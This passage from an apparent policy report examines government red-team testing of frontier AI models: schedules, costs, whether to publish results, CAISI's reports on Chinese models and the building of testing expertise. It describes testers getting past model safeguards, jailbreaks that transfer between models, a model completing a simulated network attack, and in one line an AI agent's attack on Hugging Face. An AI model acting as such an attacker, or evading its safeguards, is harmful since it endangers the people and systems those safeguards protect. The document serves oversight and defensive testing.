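Other sectors have held regular mock attacks for years. The closest comparisons are force-on-force exercises, in which a mock enemy attacks an American nuclear plant; tests that imitate how real criminals and hostile states attack banks; and the work of the US military's certified red teams.

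| | US nuclear plants | European and British banks | US military networks and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every three years | At least every three years for the EU firms that regulators select, and when regulators ask in Britain | No single interval, though new systems usually face an attack during operational testing |
| Who attacks | A mock enemy force, in an exercise led by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Mostly outside firms that meet set standards | Red teams certified by the NSA |
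| Who pays | The plant's operator, largely through fees to the NRC | The bank | The Defense Department |
| What follows | Repairs, with further inspections, penalties or a shutdown if necessary | A repair plan that the regulator reviews | The owner of the system is supposed to fix it |

None of these intervals would suit AI, because developers may release several successors to a frontier model within a year, while a nuclear plant's walls change little in three. The rules for choosing an attacker, paying for the test and making sure that somebody fixes the weaknesses would still be useful.

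The NRC defines in advance the attacker that a nuclear plant must be able to stop, including the attacker's equipment and tactics. For banks, specialists study before each test who would want to attack that particular bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the test. The European rules allow at least 12 weeks for the attack itself, nearly three times as long as an entire 30-day AI review.

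AI testers could write a similar profile. For example, a model might have to withstand a lone attacker with a biology degree, an ordinary account, $5,000 and six weeks. People would argue about the details, but developers and testers would at least be preparing for the same attacker.

Bank testing in Europe also offers a good way to avoid duplicate tests. When a bank has properly completed a European test, its regulator issues a certificate so that regulators in other EU countries can recognise the test instead of ordering their own. CAISI and UK AISI could agree to do the same for parts of a test that involve no national secrets, but the White House would first have to let British testers take part.

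In both the nuclear and banking systems, the organisation being tested pays most of the cost. This is fair and protects the programme from some budget cuts, but a bank that hires its own testers may prefer lenient ones. Minimum standards and oversight by a regulator help reduce this risk. For AI, an even safer arrangement would be for developers to pay a fee and CAISI to choose the testing firm.

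The military has the strictest control over who may attack its networks in tests. The NSA certifies the red teams, and US Cyber Command then authorises them to operate on military networks. But in 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that parts of the department hadn't consistently fixed the weaknesses that red teams had found. Certifying AI testers would similarly do little good if developers could ignore their findings.

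The nuclear system has the strongest follow-up. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections in 2025, including one at a fuel facility, and 33 completed exercises. The defenders' performance was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. A plant must correct any weaknesses that inspectors find. If the weaknesses are serious, the NRC can inspect the plant again or, at the extreme, order it to shut down.

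A high pass rate could mean that the plants are well defended or that the exercises have become predictable. The NRC seems to have favoured the first explanation. On 3 April 2026 its commissioners, citing 25 years of experience, approved changes that would cut the resources used for security inspections by about half (NRC, 2026). The agency has run force-on-force inspections since 1991, but it will stop leading the exercises by 2028. Plant operators will then run them while the NRC watches (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The agency's staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, but the commissioners chose to observe one.

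Operators know their own plants, so they may design some very good exercises, but they also have an obvious reason to design ones they can win. The change suggests that formal AI testing may not stay formal either, because a long run of good results makes the tests look like a waste of money. Government testing can also stop when funding lapses. The NRC paused its routine security inspections during the 2025 lapse in federal funding, and it finished the year with 162 security inspections of all kinds, down from 180 the year before.

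### Thirty days with one model

Suppose the authorities combine these elements to test Heron's successor before its release. The developer supplies two versions, one with safeguards and one without, and CAISI coordinates the work through TRAINS. Thirty days contain about 21 working days. The staffing numbers in the table are invented and only illustrate how the time is spent.

| Working days | Task | Who does it | Person-days |
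|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Check the access and run stored benchmarks, including DualChem | CAISI (4 people) | 8 |
| 3–10 | Find out what the version without safeguards can do | NSA on hacking (3), national laboratories on nuclear and chemical weapons (3), NIH on biology (2) | 64 |
| 3–10 | Try to get past the safeguards on the other version | A specialist firm (5) | 40 |
| 11–14 | Grade the answers without knowing which version gave them | Specialists from CISA, NIH and the laboratories who took no part in the attacks (6) | 24 |
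| 15 | Report to the developer and the government | CAISI (2) | 2 |
| 16–19 | Repair the safeguards | The developer | |
| 20–21 | Attack the repaired version | The specialist firm (5) | 10 |

The agencies' staff all work on CAISI's copy of the model and don't take a copy with them, which should ease the worry that the NSA would keep the model for its own purposes. The firm can attack the safeguards with questions that are similar to the secret ones but less sensitive, and the government specialists can then try the firm's most effective techniques with the real questions.

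This plan fits exactly on paper, but the graders run out of time first. Thirteen people are attacking the model. If each sets aside three worrying answers a day, they produce 312 answers in eight days. Two graders should read each answer, for a total of 624 readings. Six graders working eight hours a day for four days have 192 hours in total, or about 18 minutes per reading.

That may be enough to check a short piece of code, but not to check a long laboratory procedure against the scientific literature. If two readers each needed an hour per answer, 100 of the answers would take 200 hours, more than the graders have for everything.

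The simplest remedy is to start grading on day 5, while the attacks are still going on, which gives the graders ten days, or 480 hours. The difficult answers take 200 hours and the other 212 answers take about 130 at the original pace, leaving about 150 hours to resolve disagreements. This adds 36 person-days, for a total of 184. Even then, nobody could test the instructions by growing anything in a laboratory.

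The repair is harder to fit in. Four working days might be enough for a developer to adjust a filter and check that the new one doesn't block chemistry students, but they wouldn't be enough to rebuild a whole system of safeguards, as Anthropic once did.

The last attack is also short, because the firm spent 40 person-days on the original safeguards and has only ten left for the repaired ones. Suppose it found four ways through the first time, or one for every ten person-days. The developer has blocked all four, but others remain that are just as easy to find. The firm would find one of them on average in ten person-days, but about 37% of the time it would find none by chance, and the developer might conclude that the repair had worked.

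Adding testers would help only up to a point, since new testers have to learn what the others have already tried. It makes more sense to do the slow work before the 30 days begin. The NNSA's year with Claude and DualChem's 20 months both produced material that testers can reuse, and CAISI could have its questions, graders and contracts ready before a developer announces a model.

The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 end with the release to trusted partners. If the public release comes a few weeks later, the firm can use those weeks to keep attacking the repaired version. For this to work, the developer would have to agree to delay the public release if an attack succeeded.

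### Retests every three months

A retest doesn't need to repeat everything, because it only checks whether old repairs still work and whether attackers have learned anything new. Five working days each quarter might be enough for three people from CAISI and four from the firm, a total of 35 person-days. These figures are again illustrative.

CAISI's staff would replay attacks that had succeeded before, using ordinary accounts to see the same model as the public. They would also rerun the benchmarks, although a change of a point or two on 600 questions wouldn't mean much. The firm would try techniques that had appeared since the last test, including successful ones from public contests and bounty programmes. CISA could add weaknesses it had seen in its partners' systems. The weapons specialists would come back only if the developer had changed the model substantially or they had learned of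 a new threat.

A fixed schedule needs an exception for major updates. If a developer gives a model new tools two weeks after a retest, the testers should test it again then instead of waiting until the next quarter. They should also stop using questions that may have leaked, because a model trained on them will look safer than it is.

The total workload is manageable. Suppose again that five developers together release 30 major models a year, and that the testers retest each one twice because customers often keep using a model after its successor comes out. At 184 person-days for each first test and 35 for each retest, the work takes 7,620 person-days a year. If one person works 220 days a year, that is about 35 full-time jobs, not counting managers or the people who write new questions.

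Finding the specialists would be harder than paying for 35 jobs. In this example, NIH lends two biologists for eight days per model. Over 30 models, that comes to 480 days of work, more than two full-time jobs, not counting the graders. NIH could spare two biologists for an occasional exercise, but for regular testing it would have to hire replacements. Congress or the developers would therefore have to pay both CAISI and the agencies that lend specialists.

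## Whether test results should be public

After testing a model, the testers have to decide who may read about the test. The developer needs every detail to fix the model, but a hospital choosing a chatbot does not need the attacks. A test involves four kinds of information: the rules, the methods, the results and the attacks. An attacker gains nothing from knowing a rule that developers should submit models 30 days before release, but could use a working jailbreak immediately.

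### What secrecy protects

A detailed report can save an attacker a lot of work. The developer may need weeks to repair a weakness. An attack that works on one model also often works on others, as CAISI saw in Gray Swan's contest, so repairing the first model doesn't make the attack safe to publish. Even a result without details can help attackers. If they read that one model refuses fewer questions about viruses than its rivals, they know which one to try.

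Testers may also get better information if they promise to keep it confidential. Anthropic gave CAISI documents on its models' known vulnerabilities, and would presumably have objected if CAISI had planned to publish them. When testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the publicity can stop supplying models.

British experience suggests that developers tolerate more publicity than this argument implies. UK AISI has published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by name, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models the institute had tested on 95 short hacking tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI later let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Developers may not mind such results much, because a high score is also good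 advertising. They would have more reason to object to a report on how testers got past their safeguards.

### What publication adds

Unless governments publish test results, buyers have to rely on what developers publish about their own products. Researchers can repeat or improve a test if they know how the testers did it, and allied governments can use the results to warn their own banks and power companies.

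Publication also lets outsiders check the testers. An institute might soften its findings if it depends on developers' goodwill, or if its officials report informally to the White House, as CAISI's now do. Publishing the results would make this harder. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Deana El-Mallawany, lead counsel in a lawsuit over the government's testing rules, as saying that secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes.

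### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published its test results for Chinese models, starting with several DeepSeek models in September 2025. In December it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and measured the model's censorship as well as its abilities. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

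The last report before the June halt came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table compares some of DeepSeek's scores with those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the report.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
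| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32%, partly estimated | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Only a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, where each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5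 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models about two months old. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can choose benchmarks on which their models do well, or train on public tasks, deliberately or not. Some public tests are also too easy to separate strong models. On three mathematics benchmarks, both models scored at least 96%, so these tests could not show a large gap.

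CAISI's duties include comparing American AI with foreign AI, so readers might suspect it of wanting Chinese models to look bad. It took some sensible precautions. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to rule out mistakes in its set-up. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

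### The June halt

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI would continue testing and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

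Rivalry between offices over who should test models may have contributed. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. His office released the letter on 30 June with the announcement *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd (2026) argued that published findings help later researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

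Budd praised the NSA's expertise and didn't oppose its new role. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still let officials withhold a dangerous finding. His only examples were reports on Chinese models, so it's unclear from the letter how much he thought CAISI should publish about American ones.

### What CAISI publishes now

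Publication has resumed, at least for Chinese models. On 17 July, a little over five weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI (2026) released a report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Budd's letter may have helped, though officials had reportedly described the halt as a pause from the start. A joint report with UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and a report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came later. But in early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications included no report devoted to an American model and published since the halt. In its early days, by contrast, the institute published a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

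American models still appear as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives their scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI ran the American models with their filters off. These public scores measure cyber capability, for which the president's order requires a classified benchmark. The classified tasks may be more sensitive, but officials evidently don't think every such score is dangerous to publish.

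The report also describes weaknesses. GLM-5.2 never refused to continue during ten tasks that required it to develop an attack, and it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models. But none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded.

Because both governments published their test results, outsiders can compare them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. UK AISI reached the same conclusion on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to a model seven months older. The two institutes work together, so their results aren't fully independent, but they are better evidence than one government's results alone.

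*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for making the weights public. It describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, a range readers can calculate only because the institutes published the number of attempts.

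The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had got in, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. This was a useful warning for defenders, but attackers could read it too, and nobody could recall the weights once they were public. If the aim in June was to keep such information from attackers, the exception for Kimi K3 was strange. Officials may be more eager to publicise weaknesses in Chinese products. CAISI also doesn't need to protect a working relationship with Moonshot, as it does with OpenAI or Anthropic. Both explanations are plausible, and either would leave American buyers with less official information about American models than about Chinese ones.

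### A framework only the companies have seen

The administration has also kept its testing rules private. When officials went over the voluntary framework with developers on 4 August, they planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participating companies. Other developers, researchers and allied governments would have to guess what the rules are.

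Three days later Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records showing the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis. It then sued, and its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks. New models were already going through the review. Congress also had to decide, possibly by 30 September, whether to renew legal protections that the government said its GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse needed.

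The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor reported that pressure had grown after an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and the release of GPT-6 Astra, and that a coalition from the left and right had asked for the text. By 15 September the government had handed over 132 pages in the lawsuit. Marcus found almost everything blacked out except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

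On 30 October, the cyber director's office refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

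There could be good reasons to hide part of those seven pages. If the pages give the threshold at which a model becomes covered, for instance, a developer could train a model to score just below it. But officials have already briefed the developers best placed to do this. It's also hard to see why the whole document must be secret, since a deadline, a list of responsible offices or a procedure for disputes would not help an attacker.

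Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment. Whether or not that is happening here, a company that waits longer than its rival can't show that officials broke the rules if it has never seen them. Protect Democracy objects to the secrecy but supports rigorous testing of frontier models.

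### Whether Britain may test first

Governments can also share models and results with allies in confidence. In September 2026 the White House tried to delay such sharing. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the cyber director's office asked for American agencies to test models before UK AISI. A senior official said Washington wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before allies received them.

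The official's reason has some merit, because a model with a serious flaw is safer when fewer people have access to it. But if the British have to wait for the Americans to finish, they may get the model too late to help find that flaw before release.

Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It hadn't given UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and said that access was at first limited to American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to include "a broader set of domestic and international partners" as soon as possible. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged not having the model but said the institute kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

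The White House seems to have changed its mind within three weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the withdrawal a big win for Britain and reported that the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. Still, the White House made the request informally and could do so again.

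### Ways to publish part of a result

Testers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table sets out several middle courses.

| Approach | What it protects | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed report | Weaknesses the developer hasn't repaired yet | Most of the findings, eventually | It may describe a model that few people still use |
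| Redacted report | Attack methods and secret knowledge about weapons | Scores and general findings | Officials can black out embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones |
| Pooled report on many models | Which model had which weakness | Trends across the industry | Buyers can't compare products |
| Published criteria with secret test items | The questions and attacks | What the test measures and how testers grade it | Outsiders can't judge the questions |
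| Summaries shared among developers | Attacks that the public could misuse | Weaknesses that other models may share | Developers outside the group learn nothing |
| Briefings to Congress | Secrets of every kind, from the public | Enough for lawmakers to question officials | Lawmakers can't repeat what they hear |

Delayed publication works well for long-term trends. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled two years of results, and the institute has since published its internal measurement of a gap between open-weight and closed models. Buyers need results sooner. If a developer replaces its main model every two months, a report published 60 days after a model's release will come out at about the same time as the next model. Testers could instead publish as soon as they confirm that the developer has fixed the flaws they found, with a deadline so that a slow developer can't keep the report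 secret indefinitely.

An agency can publish its grading criteria and keep the test items secret, as CAISI did in its GLM-5.2 report. The report describes a private set of 30 malicious hacking requests and explains how CAISI graded the answers, but doesn't print the requests. Because the report gives the number of requests, readers can work out that a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and that small differences between scores mean little. NIST has also announced an evaluation platform that will grade models on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

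Publishing methods is easier still. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which contains draft practices for measuring uplift, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term.) Outside researchers can use the comments to correct a bad method without seeing any secret questions.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish the qualifications an organisation needs to become a trusted partner, based on what the organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it was eligible for early access and complain if a less qualified competitor got it first. The proposal would also have independent research centres check the classified cyber benchmark, but it doesn't say that officials should publish what a model must do to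 pass, which would matter more to developers.

Sharing summaries among developers makes sense for attacks that work on several models. The obvious channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Anthropic planned to share its nuclear classifier. A developer might not want competitors to know that its model failed, so CAISI could remove the developer's name before passing on the attack. CAISI should also tell capable developers outside the forum, because attackers will target their models too.

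Closed briefings would let members of Congress ask whether officials had ignored a serious finding. They would have been useful in September, when lawmakers had to consider the protections for GOLD EAGLE without a public account of how it worked. But a briefing is a weak check if the officials under scrutiny choose what to present, so lawmakers would also need staff who could read the full reports and question the testers.

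These approaches work better together. Suppose that in the 30-day test of Heron's successor, the testers found four ways past the original safeguards and a fifth past the repaired ones. The developer would get everything except the government's secrets. Other developers would get the five techniques, demonstrated on harmless questions. Congressional staff with clearances would also read the specialists' judgement of how much the model's answers would help someone build a weapon. The public would get the number of person-days of testing, the number of weaknesses found, the general kind of harm and the state of the repairs. This public summary would fit on a page, and a hospital could compare it with the summary for another company's model.

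## What expertise testing builds in government

The people who test a model learn from the work even if nobody else reads the results. Supporters of government testing therefore expect it to build expertise as well as make models safer. They expect officials who have tested many models to be better at writing rules for AI, buying it, and responding when something goes wrong. This is plausible but hard to prove. A government can also get expertise by hiring people who already have it, and a contractor who does the testing may learn more than the agency that pays for it.

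### Five kinds of expertise

"Expertise" could mean any of five abilities, and different parts of the work teach each one.

| Ability | What teaches it | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing at first hand what models can do | Attacking a model and adapting to its answers | The attackers themselves |
| Building a valid test | Writing tasks, setting pass marks and investigating odd results | Whoever writes and grades the test, including contractors |
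| Linking a model's behaviour to real threats | Grading answers alongside specialists in weapons or hacking | The testers and the specialists |
| Judging developers' claims | Trying to reproduce a developer's results | Analysts and the officials they advise |
| Responding to incidents | Rehearsing one with the people who would have to act | Managers, lawyers and defenders |

First-hand knowledge is the hardest kind to pass on. In GAO's covert tests, prewritten prompts failed and improvised ones worked. Someone can learn this from the report and still not know how to improvise.

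Agencies need people who can build tests because they can't buy a standard one. NIST officials said in interviews for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. Staff also have to interpret the results. If a model scores zero on a hacking task, they have to find out whether the task was too hard, the model refused, or the testing software crashed. Staff who have mistaken a crash for evidence that a model was safe will probably read other people's scores more carefully.

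Linking a model's behaviour to threats takes at least two people, such as a biologist and a computer scientist. When they grade answers together, the biologist sees how confidently the model makes mistakes, and the computer scientist learns which mistakes would ruin an experiment. The TRAINS Taskforce brings such people together, and they can take what they learn back to their own agencies.

CAISI got practice in judging developers' claims when its tests placed DeepSeek V4 much further behind the leading American models than DeepSeek's own figures had. An official who has seen such a discrepancy will ask the next developer how it chose its benchmarks. Knowing how to judge these claims is also useful in agencies that never test models, because their staff still have to evaluate developers' sales material.

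Officials learn very little about handling incidents from an ordinary model test, because the testers hand over their report and nobody has to decide right away whether to shut something down, or find out who is allowed to. Officials did learn about incidents from a military exercise in 1997.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The exercise ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified slides, describes it as the first large-scale test of how the Defense Department would respond to an attack on its information systems. Five of the military's major commands took part, along with the CIA, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and Transportation.

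A red team from the NSA played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, who wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards those countries. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructed the scenario from records that the red team's leader, Michael Sare, had obtained through freedom of information requests. It had three parts:

1. An attack on electricity and emergency phone lines in several cities, including Chicago and Los Angeles. This part was simulated, but the organisers based it on an assessment of real weaknesses.
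2. An attack on the military's own networks. The red team really did break into many computers, where it changed and removed data and interrupted email.
3. Physical attacks. Role-players staged the hijacking of a ship, and the scenario included hostages and attacks on satellite-tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii.

The red team used hacking tools that anyone could get. Keith Abernethy, who chose its targets, said the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that the team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

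A software scan would have found many of the technical weaknesses, but the exercise also exposed organisational ones. According to the slides, the department had no process for coordinating its defence and little ability to detect an attack, and national decision-making was too slow to keep up. The defenders also struggled to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, which determined whether the police or the military should respond. Major General John Campbell, who later commanded the department's first joint cyber unit, said that nobody had been in charge of defending its networks, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999).

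The organisers reported the results quickly. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, another set of declassified slides, lists briefings for senior commanders on 25 June and for the presidential commission on critical infrastructure the next day. The defence secretary's briefing was due on 3 July, 20 days after the exercise ended.

The exercise taught senior officials that they had a problem well before the department learned to deal with it. In February 1998, eight months after the exercise, intruders broke into Defense Department computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Officials called the incident Solar Sunrise and worried that it might be connected with possible operations in the Gulf. The FBI traced it to two 16-year-old boys in California, who may have had a foreign mentor. According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, Solar Sunrise confirmed the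 findings of the exercise. The department still had no effective warning system, its tools for detecting intruders were inadequate, and the legal questions were still open.

### How far it led to Cyber Command

In December 1998 the department set up the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, with Campbell in command. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) dates the task force's full operation to June 1999, two years after the exercise. Through several reorganisations, the task force became part of US Cyber Command, which formed in 2010 and became a full combatant command in 2018.

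The link between the exercise and the task force is strong. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, quotes Campbell as saying that "really the whole reason that JTF-CND existed was ELIGIBLE RECEIVER". He was well placed to know, since his office had been responsible for the military's response to major cyber incidents before the task force existed. But the exercise wasn't the only cause:

- Defence leaders had publicly admitted by 1995 that outsiders could attack military networks, and it soon became clear that foreigners were probing government systems, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*.
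- The department had secretly predicted the rise of "information warfare" as early as 1992, according to the Hoover Institution's *US Cyber Command’s First Decade*.
- Solar Sunrise was a real intrusion, so nobody could dismiss it as a game.

Officials might well have created the task force after Solar Sunrise even without the exercise, though perhaps later and with less idea of what it should do. The exercise's link to Cyber Command is weaker, because 13 years and several reorganisations separate the two. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, gives the exercise more limited credit in E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*. He said it was useful because it got the attention of people who wouldn't otherwise have thought about cybersecurity.

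Paying attention to a risk is useful, but it doesn't build the skill to respond to it. The NSA's red team already knew how to break into computers before the Eligible Receiver exercise in June 1997, and the people it attacked learned the most. Most tests of AI models have no defenders, so the testers get better at attacking, while the officials who would have to respond to a dangerous model may not take part. In an exercise closer to Eligible Receiver, organizers would tell officials that someone is using Heron's successor to attack hospitals, then observe who has the authority to act, whom they call at the developer, and how long it takes.

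The exercise also lasted only five days. It is good evidence that a single dramatic failure can lead a government to build a permanent organisation, but weaker evidence that regular testing makes officials steadily more competent. The organisation it led to is a better guide to whether regular testing has that effect. Route Fifty's *Cyber Command grew from 12 years of work* (2010) credits the task force's early lessons with guiding later government policy. Its source is Robert Lamb, the task force's former chief of staff and by then a senior vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

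### The people at CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is small, but many people think it has some of the best technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. He was already an expert when he joined, so his presence shows that a testing body can attract skilled people, but not that testing made them skilled. Attracting such people is still a benefit. Few other government jobs offer access to unreleased frontier models, and a specialist who wants to work on them might not join an office that only writes guidance.

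CAISI's budget limits how many such people it can employ. Suppose each staff member costs $250,000 a year, including overheads. CAISI's regular $10 million would pay for 40 people, and the roughly $15 million it has this year, including its loan, would pay for about 60, with nothing left for computing in either case. The 35 full-time jobs in the earlier example of a regular testing programme would cost $8.75 million, almost 90% of the regular budget.

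UK AISI is in a much better position than CAISI. It has more staff and may also have nearly twice as much money per employee, and it could spend the extra on salaries, computing, or outside research. Developers can usually still pay more than either institute, so both depend partly on people who prefer public service or value the access.

The British institute's leadership has also changed. It appointed an interim director in September 2025, and a year later Henry de Zoete was in charge. Its testing doesn't seem to have suffered, since in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still crediting it with finding vulnerabilities.

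### CAISI's three leaders in 2026

CAISI had a much rougher year. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days after he started, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the department, which thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in a different direction while he was still going through the hiring formalities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) is closer to Transformer's account, describing the director as "hired and then fired within days".

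Whichever version is right, CAISI lost a leader with recent experience inside two frontier developers. The episode may also discourage other recruits. Most people who know frontier models well work for a handful of companies, and some will hesitate to join a government office if their last employer could count against them.

Chris Fall, who took over CAISI, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned after about three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISI still had no permanent leader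 on 8 November, and the post had by then been vacant for longer than Fall had held it.

Directors don't usually write the tests, but they gain experience in handling incidents. During the dispute over Mythos in June, Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. This was the kind of emergency that the government most needs to learn from, and he was leaving about five weeks later. CAISI kept testing models throughout.

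CAISI may also lose three senior officials. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move them to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

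The move could strengthen or weaken the government's expertise. The White House would gain three people who know what a test result means, and it seems to have had too few such people involved in June. But CAISI would have three fewer people to train new testers, and ABC News reports that other staff have already left.

### Skill that stays with the contractor

A government can run a large testing programme and learn very little from it if a firm does all the difficult work. Scale's agreement with CAISI is a mild example. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company had the expertise in building evaluations, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. This division of work is sensible for a first benchmark, but if it is the same for the tenth, the government will have more scores and may be no better at building a test.

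Agencies could reduce the problem by requiring in the agreement that the firm hand over the software, questions and grading notes, and let government staff do part of the work. The staff could then run the second round themselves while the firm watches. This would be slower and probably more expensive, and an agency in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

Buying expertise can make sense when an agency rarely needs it, as with a specialist in one brand of industrial control system who is needed for two weeks a year. But the agency still needs somebody who can judge the specialist's work, and several agencies seem to lack such people. Officials at all five agencies that GAO examined said they had trouble getting access to technical experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), staff buying an AI system to help assess veterans' claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier.

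### Staff who leave

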